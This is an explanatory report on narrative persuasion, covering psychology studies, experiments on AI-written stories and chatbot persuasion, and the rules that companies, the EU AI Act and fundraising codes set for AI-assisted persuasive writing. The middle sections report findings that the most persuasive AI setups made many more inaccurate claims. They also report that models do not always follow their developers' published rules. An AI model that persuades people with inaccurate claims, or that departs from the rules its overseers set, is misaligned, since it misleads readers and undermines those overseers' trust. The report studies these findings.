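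The third experiment, with 274 students, again linked transportation to beliefs about violence and justice, but not reliably to beliefs about psychiatric patients. Green and Brock first succeeded in changing how transported people were in the fourth experiment, with 258 students. It used "Two Were Left", a story in which a starving boy and his dog are adrift on the ice and neither can bring himself to kill the other. Transportation averaged 63.81 among students who read the story normally and 58.97 among those who had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the students looking for difficult words 4.65, and a control group who had not read the story 4.50.

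Absorption therefore seems to have helped the story change beliefs, but not necessarily by preventing objections. Looking for difficult words takes readers' attention away from the story without making them more critical of it. The students who did this also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for recall scores, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they adjusted for the thoughts students had listed.

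### What the meta-analyses found

Three meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, address different questions about stories. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) examined whether people who are more transported into a story agree with it more. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) compared stories with non-story persuasive texts, both immediately and at a later follow-up. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) looked at resistance, which includes anger and the feeling of being pressured as well as counterarguing.

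Some results below are correlations (*r*). Others use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Laer and colleagues | Transportation and agreement with the story | 132 effect sizes from 76 articles, for all outcomes together | *r* = 0.26 for beliefs, 0.44 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions |
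| Van Laer and colleagues | Transportation and critical thoughts | Part of the same data | *r* = −0.20 |
| Oschatz and Marker | Persuasion by stories and by other texts, immediately | 51 effect sizes from 14 studies; 2,834 people | *d* = 0.14 |
| Oschatz and Marker | The same, at follow-up | 66 effect sizes from 14 studies; 2,459 people | *d* = 0.16 |
| Ratcliff and Sun | Resistance to stories and to other messages | 15 effect sizes from 9 experiments | *d* = −0.213 |
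| Ratcliff and Sun | Engagement with a story and resistance | 63 effect sizes from 25 studies | *r* = −0.131 |

*Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) reports results from other meta-analyses in its literature review. Tukachinsky and Tokunaga (2013) found a correlation of 0.32 between transportation and outcomes such as beliefs and attitudes. Braddock and Dillard (2016) compared reading a story with receiving no message and found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions.

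Readers who are more absorbed in a story tend to raise fewer objections to it, but the link is weak. With a correlation of −0.20, differences in absorption, or transportation, predict about 4% of the variation in critical thoughts. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people may stay critical when a story matters to them personally, because they are reading partly for information.

Stories also have only a small advantage over other persuasive texts. With a *d* of 0.14, a randomly chosen story reader would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 54 times in 100. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.07, far below the correlations between transportation and agreement. The gap exists partly because the other texts persuade people too. It may also exist partly because readers who were sympathetic from the start became more absorbed and agreed more. Green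 and Brock's check is evidence against this for "Murder at the Mall", but it involved only 50 people.

Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation explained the advantage of stories. It explained very little of the immediate advantage and none that they could detect later, though they had too few studies to be sure. Stories did better than other texts on attitudes and intentions, but not reliably better or worse on beliefs at either time. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narrative evidence raised people's perceived risk and intention to act, whereas the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances. Stories may therefore be better at getting people to act on what they already believe, as Dan's story is meant to do in the road-safety campaign, than at giving them new beliefs.

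### One story, three audiences

The persuasive effect of stories varies widely around the average. Shen and colleagues (2015) found that health stories were, on average, slightly more persuasive than other health messages (*r* = 0.06). When O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the data, they calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.24, so a new health story could easily be less persuasive than another kind of message.

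Xu and colleagues showed that the same story can affect people differently. Their story followed Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, and argued for policies that would help. A second text argued for the same policies without characters or plot. They tested both texts on 1,747 American adults, 297 state legislators and 500 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants.

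Only the Prolific participants responded roughly as the transportation-imagery model predicts. The story transported them more than the other text did (5.30 against 4.95 on a seven-point scale), though it did not reduce their counterarguing. The story transported the general public slightly less than the other text did (5.07 against 5.21), and they argued against it more (3.05 against 2.83). Both texts transported the legislators equally, but the legislators argued more against the story (3.45 against 2.93).

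The effects on support for the policies were just as varied. The story persuaded some members of the public who had opposed them, even though it increased objections overall. It made legislators less willing to promote the policies, an effect that seems to have come from Republicans who were already opposed. The results come from a single pair of texts, and the Prolific study took place after COVID-19 had closed many childcare centres. The results still show that a story can persuade people without making them less critical.

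In all three samples, people who objected more supported the policies less, with correlations between −0.66 and −0.88. People who already dislike a policy will naturally object to a message in favour of it, so the correlations don't show that objecting protected anyone from persuasion.

### What fewer objections could mean

Even if readers raise fewer objections to Dan's story than to a leaflet about phones and driving, that wouldn't by itself show that the story bypassed their reason. People also raise few objections to a sound proof, because their reasoning leads them to accept it.

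The story may have suppressed scrutiny that readers would otherwise have applied. The best evidence for this is a study by Krause and Rucker (2020), which Green and Appel summarise. Stories tended to reduce people's processing of arguments, so a story may persuade better than plain facts when the arguments are weak, and worse when they are strong. Comparing strong and weak arguments is more informative than counting objections, because a critical reader should be harder to persuade with a bad argument. If the finding is right, absorbed readers may also underrate good arguments. However, Green and Appel point out that many stories contain no explicit arguments and persuade by showing what people do and what happens as a result.

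A story may also give readers less to object to. Readers can dispute a leaflet's statement that psychiatric patients should never go out unsupervised, but "Murder at the Mall" contains no such statement. When Green and Brock asked readers to list their thoughts, they could not classify responses such as "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life" as for or against restrictions on patients.

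A realistic story may also be hard to fault. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man who attends his college fraternity reunion. Students who found the story more realistic were more transported. So were those who knew about fraternity life or were close to someone gay, which suggests that absorption doesn't depend on losing sight of relevant facts. However, the students close to someone gay may already have been more sympathetic.

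Giving readers less to object to can be manipulative. A writer may leave a claim unstated because readers would reject it if it were stated. "Murder at the Mall" can leave people more suspicious of psychiatric patients in general, though a single killing is very poor evidence for that suspicion.

Alternatively, readers may be busy understanding someone else's situation. Working out why Dan looked at the message takes reasoning, but not about whether phones are dangerous. Readers may also argue with a character who behaves badly while accepting the story as a whole, as Green and Appel note. A reader who thinks "Put the phone down, you idiot" is objecting to Dan, as the campaign's makers hope.

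### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the quality of the reasoning and see whether readers notice. They could write two versions of Dan's story. In one, a police officer explains that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres during a two-second glance at a phone. In the other, she says that crashes fell in a nearby town after drivers there pledged to put their phones away, and that the town closed its main road the same year. Two leaflets would give the same reasons without characters. Each participant would read one of the four texts, chosen at random, say how willing they were to sign a pledge, and then judge how good the reason was.

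If stories make readers less critical, the flawed reason should reduce support less in the story than in the leaflet. Story readers should also miss the flaw more often, even though they can see it when someone points to the passage. If stories merely give readers less to object to, these differences should disappear, because both texts now contain the same claim.

To test whether understanding matters, the researchers would need another pair of stories, one that shows Dan's thoughts and one that describes the same events from outside. If understanding matters, the version with Dan's thoughts should be more persuasive. Its readers should also be better at explaining why a normally careful person looks at a phone, and no worse at spotting the flaw.

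Changing people's level of absorption directly would be less useful. According to Green and Appel, researchers have lowered it by giving people a second task, such as counting how often a number appears on the screen, but have not managed to raise it above its normal level. A second task also takes up attention that people need to find flaws.

### Whether reflection afterwards restores scrutiny

A temporary loss of scrutiny would matter less if readers regained it before acting. Someone who finishes Dan's story can usually think for a while before signing a pledge. Green and Brock's readers had a similar chance to reconsider in the false-notes task, with the text in front of them and instructions to find faults. The more transported readers still found fewer faults, either because they had not become critical again or because there was little to find.

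Reflection can even strengthen a story's effect. Green and Appel describe studies by Hamby and colleagues in which stories reminded people of experiences that supported the message, and these memories helped explain why readers who were more transported agreed more with it. A driver who has read about Dan may remember a near miss of her own. The memory is relevant evidence, but she is less likely to recall the many times she glanced at her phone and nothing happened.

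Learning that a story is false may not undo its effect. After people had read a story, Green and Donahue (2011) told them it was untrue, either because the author had lied or because of a publishing error. Readers thought badly of the dishonest author, but their attitudes had still moved towards the story's view. This isn't always a failure of reasoning, since learning that Dan never existed is no reason to think phones are safe. It would be a failure if the invented events were the only evidence for the belief.

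Stories seem to keep their advantage over other texts as time passes. In Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis, the advantage was about as large at follow-up as at first. The follow-ups took place about two months later on average, and up to 180 days later. But people may not have thought about the story again in that time. A more direct test would ask a random half of readers to write down the best objection to the story's message before reporting their own beliefs.

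### Whether stories can improve reasoning

Stories may also correct poor reasoning. Many drivers know that using a phone is dangerous but do it anyway. On Noggle's account of manipulation, people should pay attention to whatever is relevant to their decision. Picturing a dead cyclist may help drivers do this more than a table of road deaths would. Stories can teach facts as well. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis showing that people understand and remember stories better than expository texts. They also cite a study of a film about cervical cancer, in which viewers who were more transported into the story learned more.

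Stories can also make readers consider people they usually ignore. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Cohen and colleagues, also described by Green and Appel, participants read about two characters who disagreed over demonstrations about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on an Israeli campus. Readers who were more transported ended up with more moderate views. So did readers who identified with the character they disagreed with, while those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme.

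Critics can reply that vividness works equally well for a misleading example. "Murder at the Mall" makes a real danger vivid, but one stabbing is almost no evidence of how common stabbings are. Warning readers that an example is unusual may not prevent it from misleading them. Strange and Leung (1999) told people that a story about a student who dropped out of school was not typical, and the story still influenced what they thought caused students to drop out.

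Stories can also turn people against others. A meta-analysis by Banas and colleagues (2020) found that positive media portrayals of other groups reduced prejudice and negative ones increased it. Sympathy for Stowe's characters could correct a reader's indifference to enslaved people, while *The Poisonous Mushroom* taught children to fear their Jewish neighbours.

Defenders of stories could answer that dishonestly selected statistics also mislead people, so the problem is the selection and not the absorption. That is largely right, but a misleading selection may be harder to notice in a story. A leaflet that generalized from one killing to all psychiatric patients would have to state that step, and readers could question it. In a story, readers may take the step themselves without noticing. Whoever writes Dan's story should therefore write out the conclusion readers will probably draw and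 check whether the evidence supports it.

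## Estimating how far AI-written stories change minds

Most research on narrative persuasion used stories by human writers, so it gives the road-safety campaign only a rough idea of what to expect if an AI assistant writes the story about Dan. Researchers have tested whether AI-written stories work as well as human ones and whether they change more minds than a page of facts, but few of these experiments measured beliefs after people had read a complete story by a recent model. Even for AI persuasion in general, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could include only seven studies. Their measures of success ranged from attitude change to readers' opinions of how effective a message was.

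### AI stories and human stories

In an early study, *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024), Chu and Liu compared stories by ChatGPT with stories by humans. Readers argued against the AI stories about as much as against the human ones, or less. They were no more absorbed in the AI stories, so deeper absorption can't explain any reduction in objections. The AI stories may have given readers less to object to.

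Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of stories in *I, ChatGPT*. They asked 100 German students to each write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 tasks to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Another 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random, and the researchers didn't mention AI to them until the end of the survey. Using so many stories makes it less likely that one unusually good or bad plot determined the result.

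The students' stories transported readers slightly more than ChatGPT's did (4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.21). If one reader of each kind of story were chosen at random, the student's reader would report being more transported about 56 times in 100. Enjoyment, appreciation and perceived novelty did not differ reliably. Appel and colleagues attribute the difference in transportation to personal pronouns, which the students used more often. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and only 0.2% of ChatGPT's. But no experiment varied the pronouns, so something else that goes with first-person narration could be responsible. If the pronouns do matter, a user can ask for a story in the first person.

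The experiment did not measure beliefs, but the effect of the difference in absorption can be roughly estimated. Van Laer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between absorption, which they call transportation, and attitudes. Even if absorption caused the entire correlation, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations in absorption would shift attitudes by only about 0.09 standard deviations (0.21 × 0.44). The students were not professional writers and had 50 minutes, while GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Other comparisons have favoured AI. Appel and colleagues cite Raffloer and Green (2025), whose readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. For now, the campaign could reasonably expect an AI-written story about Dan to persuade about as well as one by a competent human writer.

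### Experiments from 2026

Two more recent experiments measured whether AI-written narratives changed people's views on policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about themselves. Participants answered questions about their lives, and the program wrote an opening in which a policy problem affected them. In the science funding experiment, the story had them waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Whenever participants paused, the program suggested a continuation they could accept or ignore. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

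Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for cyberattacks on satellites. The effects on attitudes differed much more between the two topics. For science funding (1,007 participants), writing the personal story shifted attitudes 0.16 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story and 0.10 more than unrelated writing, though the second difference was not statistically significant. For satellites (894 participants), it shifted attitudes 0.54 more than the expert's story and 0.67 more than unrelated writing.

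Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject divides people less. Familiarity may matter too, since people who said they knew little about science funding moved 0.32 standard deviations further with the personal story than with the expert's, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. But the second experiment also used more attitude questions with finer scales, so the subject may not account for the whole difference.

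We also can't credit the result to the AI's prose. The expert's story about science funding described a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so the two stories differed in plot as well as in who wrote them and whom they were about. The designers had also instructed the program not to attribute thoughts or feelings to the participants, who mostly supplied the emotion themselves while the program supplied concrete detail.

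The climate letters to parents were less successful. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* compared a factual report with a letter from a stranger in 2050 and a letter from the reader's own future child, which used details the parent had supplied about the child. Support for a package of climate policies was almost identical in the three groups. Parents who read the letters gave a 50-cent bonus to charity more often (by 3 and 4 percentage points), but chance could easily explain this. The letters also made good climate outcomes seem less likely to parents.

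That result is uncertain because the factual report may have persuaded people too, and because the main analysis excluded anyone who had not opened both of the futures offered. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If some kinds of parents were more likely to abandon the letters, the groups were no longer fully comparable. Even so, both sets of experiments changed how people felt about an issue more reliably than what they wanted done about it.

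### Storytelling and information in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, included storytelling as one of several methods. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

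For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions, for the model. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven told it to do one of the following:

- present facts and evidence
- share personal experiences and build compelling narratives
- draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing
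- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's moral values, or moral reframing
- use techniques from parliamentary debates
- choose freely among all these methods.

The information prompt worked best, persuading people by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic prompt. Its average advantage across the experiments was 2.29 points. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. The article's main text has no separate figure for storytelling. Since storytelling came second at best, it beat the basic prompt by at most 1.37 points, so its total effect was at most about 9.7 points and may have been much lower.

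Hackenburg and colleagues also tested single messages of about 200 words, which are closer to a printed text than a conversation is. Messages written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and those written by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 points further. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Telling the model about the person added less than half a point on average, surprisingly little given how much people worry about personalised persuasion. Extra training had a larger effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the most promising of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The charity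 that keeps whichever of its fifty letters raises the most money is using a similar selection process, and it may also end up with less accurate letters without anyone intending it.

### More facts and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

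An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. Accuracy fell when the most persuasive models received the information prompt. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with the other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

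The combinations of model, training and prompt that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Conversations using these combinations contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

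The models' errors do not seem to explain their persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training models on earlier successful conversations made their claims more accurate without reliably changing how persuasive they were. Correcting the mistakes in a persuasive text may therefore do little to weaken its effect.

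These counts probably make stories look less misleading than they are. A fact-checker can assess a claim that road deaths have doubled, but Dan's glance at his phone is fictional and isn't a claim about real drivers. Checking the facts in "Murder at the Mall" would miss what readers conclude about psychiatric patients in general. The accuracy figures show how often factual persuasion is inaccurate, but we have no comparable figure for the false impressions that stories leave.

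### Newer models and an older forum

The advantage of facts does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about the minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. On the immigration question, the first experiment also compared the chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

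Chen and colleagues randomly gave the models either a plain request to persuade or the information prompt that Hackenburg's group had used. The information prompt gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, it moved 14.0% of people on the minimum wage, compared with 13.7% for the plain prompt. On immigration, it moved 15.8%, compared with 18.4% for the plain prompt. The information prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points.

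To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using named sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association. This does not establish that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call only to someone who already seems to be changing their mind. Storytelling was not among the ten strategies, so the results do not show that stories work better than evidence.

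More direct evidence for stories comes from ordinary people arguing online. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, analysed 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015, well before ChatGPT. They trained a program to score how much each comment resembled a story. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta, after adjusting for comment length and differences between users.

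Because deltas are rare, an odds ratio of 1.57 corresponds to a small absolute difference. Only about 1.1% of comments received one, and for a comment with that chance, the higher odds would mean a chance of about 1.8%. Most of the association came from comments that seemed likely to make readers curious about missing information. Clear characters and a sequence of events mattered much less. After accounting for the other features, surprise was associated with slightly fewer deltas.

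We can't tell from this whether the stories changed anyone's mind, because someone with direct experience of a problem is more likely to tell a story about it and may also understand it better. Earlier studies of the same forum, including one by some of the same researchers, found weaker links between stories and persuasion. Nabhani and colleagues think this is partly because those studies mostly sorted comments into stories and non-stories, whereas theirs scored how story-like each comment was.

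### Which results are causal

Several of these studies contain both an experiment and a correlation, which are easy to confuse.

| Finding | What researchers assigned at random | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Students' stories were slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's (Appel and colleagues) | Which story each person read | Causal for these stories; the explanation by pronouns is a correlation |
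| Writing a personal story changed attitudes, mainly about satellites (Ashkinaze and colleagues) | Which writing or reading task people did | Causal for the whole package, not for any one part of it |
| The information prompt persuaded more and made the most persuasive models less accurate (Hackenburg and colleagues) | The prompt | Causal for the models tested |
| More claims went with more persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | The prompt, but not the number of claims alone | Correlation |
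| The information prompt had no overall advantage (Chen and colleagues) | The prompt | Experimental, for two issues |
| Citing evidence was unrelated to attitude change (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing that separates evidence from other strategies | Correlation |
| Comments that were more like stories earned more deltas (Nabhani and colleagues) | Nothing | Correlation |

The studies whose results on stories and facts seem to conflict are therefore not equally strong. One large experiment found that asking models for facts made them more persuasive, and another found that the effect depended on the model. The forum results are a reason to test stories more carefully, but they don't contradict either experiment.

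### Why the findings may differ

Conversation suits facts because a model discussing the minimum wage can answer each doubt with a new figure, whereas a story usually needs a reader who will stay with it from beginning to end. A chatbot's anecdote between two arguments does not do what a complete story about Dan would. Earlier work on AI persuasion often used single texts, as Bai and colleagues did with GPT-3-generation models in *AI-generated messages can be used to persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). For the campaign, the most useful experiment would compare a complete story with an equally well-written leaflet.

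How far a story changes minds also depends on its subject. Hackenburg's group asked about public policy, where one person's experience is weak evidence. ChangeMyView also covers more personal questions. In one thread, someone argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. The reply that won a delta came from a person who had pretended to be someone else on dates until several people gave them that advice. If the question is whether the advice ever helps anyone, a single true story is strong evidence.

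A person had also chosen to tell that story because it fitted the discussion. A model told to use personal experiences must invent or borrow them, even when a statistic would answer the question better. Stories on the forum may succeed partly because people know when to tell one.

The ranking could also change over time. Chen and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation. Oschatz and Marker found that the small advantage of stories over other texts was about the same two months later. In a different study, more than half the effect of GPT-4o's conversations had gone after one month. These results should not be compared directly, but a story that does worse at first might still catch up.

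Finally, the studies use different scales. In the British experiments, a 10-point effect is an average shift in agreement. In the American ones, it means that the share of people on one side rose by 10 percentage points, which can happen when people near the middle move only slightly.

It seems reasonable to guess that the story about Dan would shift readers' views by a few points on a 100-point scale, compared with reading nothing. The 200-word AI messages shifted views on political issues by 6 or 7 points, but most drivers already believe that phones are dangerous, which leaves less room for change. The effect would probably fade over the following month. It is much less certain whether the story would change how people drive, since the climate letters had no clear effect even on what parents did with 50 cents.

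### Why strictness should not depend on form

Suppose the campaign asks an assistant for the story about Dan and a leaflet with twenty facts about phones and driving. A reviewer worried about emotional manipulation might study every line of the story and approve the leaflet after a quick look. Yet if 38% of the leaflet's claims were wrong, the same rate as for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the information prompt, it would contain seven or eight errors. Newer models may do better, and that rate comes from political arguments, not road safety leaflets. But a factual style doesn't guarantee that the facts are right, and readers may trust a number more readily than an invented character.

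The reviewer should hold both texts to the same standard by asking what readers are likely to believe afterwards and whether it is true. This means looking up each claim in the leaflet, and checking what the story's plot implies as well as any facts its characters mention.

How strongly a text persuades does not show whether it manipulates. An accurate leaflet might move readers by 10 points because it gives them good reasons, while a letter with a false deadline might be an attempt to manipulate even if it changes nobody's mind. But mistakes do more harm when a text has a large effect, especially if it will reach many people. If one draft about Dan persuaded twice as many readers as another, the campaign should find out why before choosing it. The more persuasive draft might explain more clearly how far a car travels during a two-second glance, or it might hint that the reader's own child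 will be next.

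## Deciding which requests to accept and on what terms

An assistant has to decide whether to write Dan's story before anyone can review it. Most requests are easy to decide. An assistant should write a ghost story for a birthday party and refuse to write a pamphlet that recruits teenagers to a terrorist group. The difficult requests tend to combine an ordinary purpose with a questionable method, as when a charity wants to mention each donor's recent bereavement, or an app maker wants a character to beg users not to leave. Company rules, European law and professional codes settle some of these cases, but the rest require judgement about the reader and the stakes.

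### Company rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 rests on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which seems to include readers as well as users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Both have the same absolute limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, and the same basic ranking of instructions. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of developers (the businesses that build products on its models), then those of users. Developers and users can change many defaults but cannot override the highest,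 or "root", rules.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) permits most persuasion on request and gives detailed examples. The model should write an essay arguing that buildings should be limited to three storeys, or one arguing that Stalin was a good leader. If a user says that taxes are bad and asks to be convinced otherwise, the model should try. It should not insist on balance in fiction and roleplay. The 2026 version still lets users ask for one side, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

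OpenAI is much stricter about what the model does on its own initiative. The model must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. By default it should not mislead third parties either, but an explicit instruction can override this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model supplies them.

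Satire is an easy case because its readers expect invention. A charity that asks for a false deadline is also giving an explicit instruction, but its donors expect honest facts. If the request amounts to fraud, OpenAI's separate rule against helping with illegal behaviour applies. Otherwise, the donors' main protection is OpenAI's usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a text after the model has written it. Donors may reasonably want better protection.

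A separate root-level OpenAI rule bars content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows political content for a broad audience. The model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir up 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain against the government. In the last two cases, it should offer an untargeted alternative.

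The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 permits Claude to appeal to people's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This is close to Noggle's account of manipulation. But the rule covers Claude's own attempts to influence people. A persuasive essay written at a user's request does not count as a lie, because neither Claude nor the user takes it as Claude's sincere opinion. When deciding whether to help someone else deceive or manipulate, Claude has to weigh the harm against the benefits of helping.

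Both companies therefore separate the assistant's own claims from text it writes for someone else, and both leave the second kind more open. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. A moving story that uses one dubious device to support a decent cause is a hard case.

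Models do not always follow their companies' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, mainly by having a company's model judge its own answers against those rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 79% but scored lower on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI still admits its models fall short of the Spec.

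### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain AI practices outright, and the largest fines for breaking it are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
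- The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

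Neither ban comes close to covering Dan's story. More surprisingly, they may not cover the letter that uses a dead child to sell life insurance to a bereaved parent. Grief is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer might argue that a recent death puts someone in a specific social situation. Even then, an overpriced policy may not be a significant harm. The harm condition prevents the bans from covering ordinary advertising, but it also permits a good deal that most people would call manipulative.

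The European Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act's preamble states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. It also states that a company can break the ban without intending harm.

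It is less clear how Article 5 applies when an assistant drafts a letter that a person then edits, prints and posts. The ban concerns AI systems that use manipulative techniques, and here a person stands between the system and the reader. Older EU consumer law may be more useful. It forbids sellers to claim falsely that a product will be available for only a very limited time in order to rush the buyer, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. But that rule protects consumers dealing with traders, and would not obviously protect a donor from a charity's false deadline.

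### Standards from advertising and fundraising

AI developers increasingly publish rules for their models but have little independent guidance on writing them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). People who tell emotional stories for a living have had such guidance for longer. In 2001, Sherry Baker and David Martinson proposed the TARES test for advertising and public relations. Dan's story can show how each of its five parts works.

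Truthfulness requires the message to leave a true overall impression, which is a higher standard than having no false sentences. The story would fail this standard if it implied that most glances at a phone end in a death. Authenticity requires the persuader to believe in the cause and be willing to vouch for the appeal in person. An assistant can't do this in the ordinary sense, so somebody at the campaign has to.

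Respect means treating readers as people who can make up their own minds. Equity means persuading them fairly, without exploiting gaps in their knowledge or understanding. Social responsibility means considering the effect on the public as well as on the reader. A story about Dan might do the public some harm if it persuaded drivers but left them convinced that cyclists are always the victims of young men.

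Equity probably adds the most to the companies' rules. A donor who opens a charity's letter does not know that a program has read ten years of her correspondence and chosen the first lines to match. Even if every sentence is true, the two sides are badly unequal. The test's weakness is that it doesn't weight its principles, so it gives a campaign no guidance when the most respectful version would save the fewest lives.

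Fundraising codes also protect the people in the story. Dóchas, the Irish association of development charities, adopted a code on images and messages in 2007. Its signatories agree to represent people's situations truthfully and in context, avoid stereotypes and sensationalism, and use case studies with the full understanding and permission of the people concerned. Where possible, those people should be able to tell their own stories.

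A charity using an AI assistant can easily evade this code without noticing. If it lacks permission to describe a real child, it can ask for an invented one. No individual suffers, but the community the child supposedly comes from has no say in how donors see it. Rewriting a true account causes a different problem. A mother who agreed to a plain description of her son's illness has not agreed to a version in which he whispers a last wish. An assistant that receives a real case should leave out feelings and speech that nobody reported, or say which lines it invented so that the charity can ask for her consent.

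### What should change the answer

The companies' rules and the codes do not settle how to handle many requests. In these cases, the assistant can write the story, write it with conditions, ask for something it needs, or decline all or part of the request. The choice depends mostly on five facts about the request.

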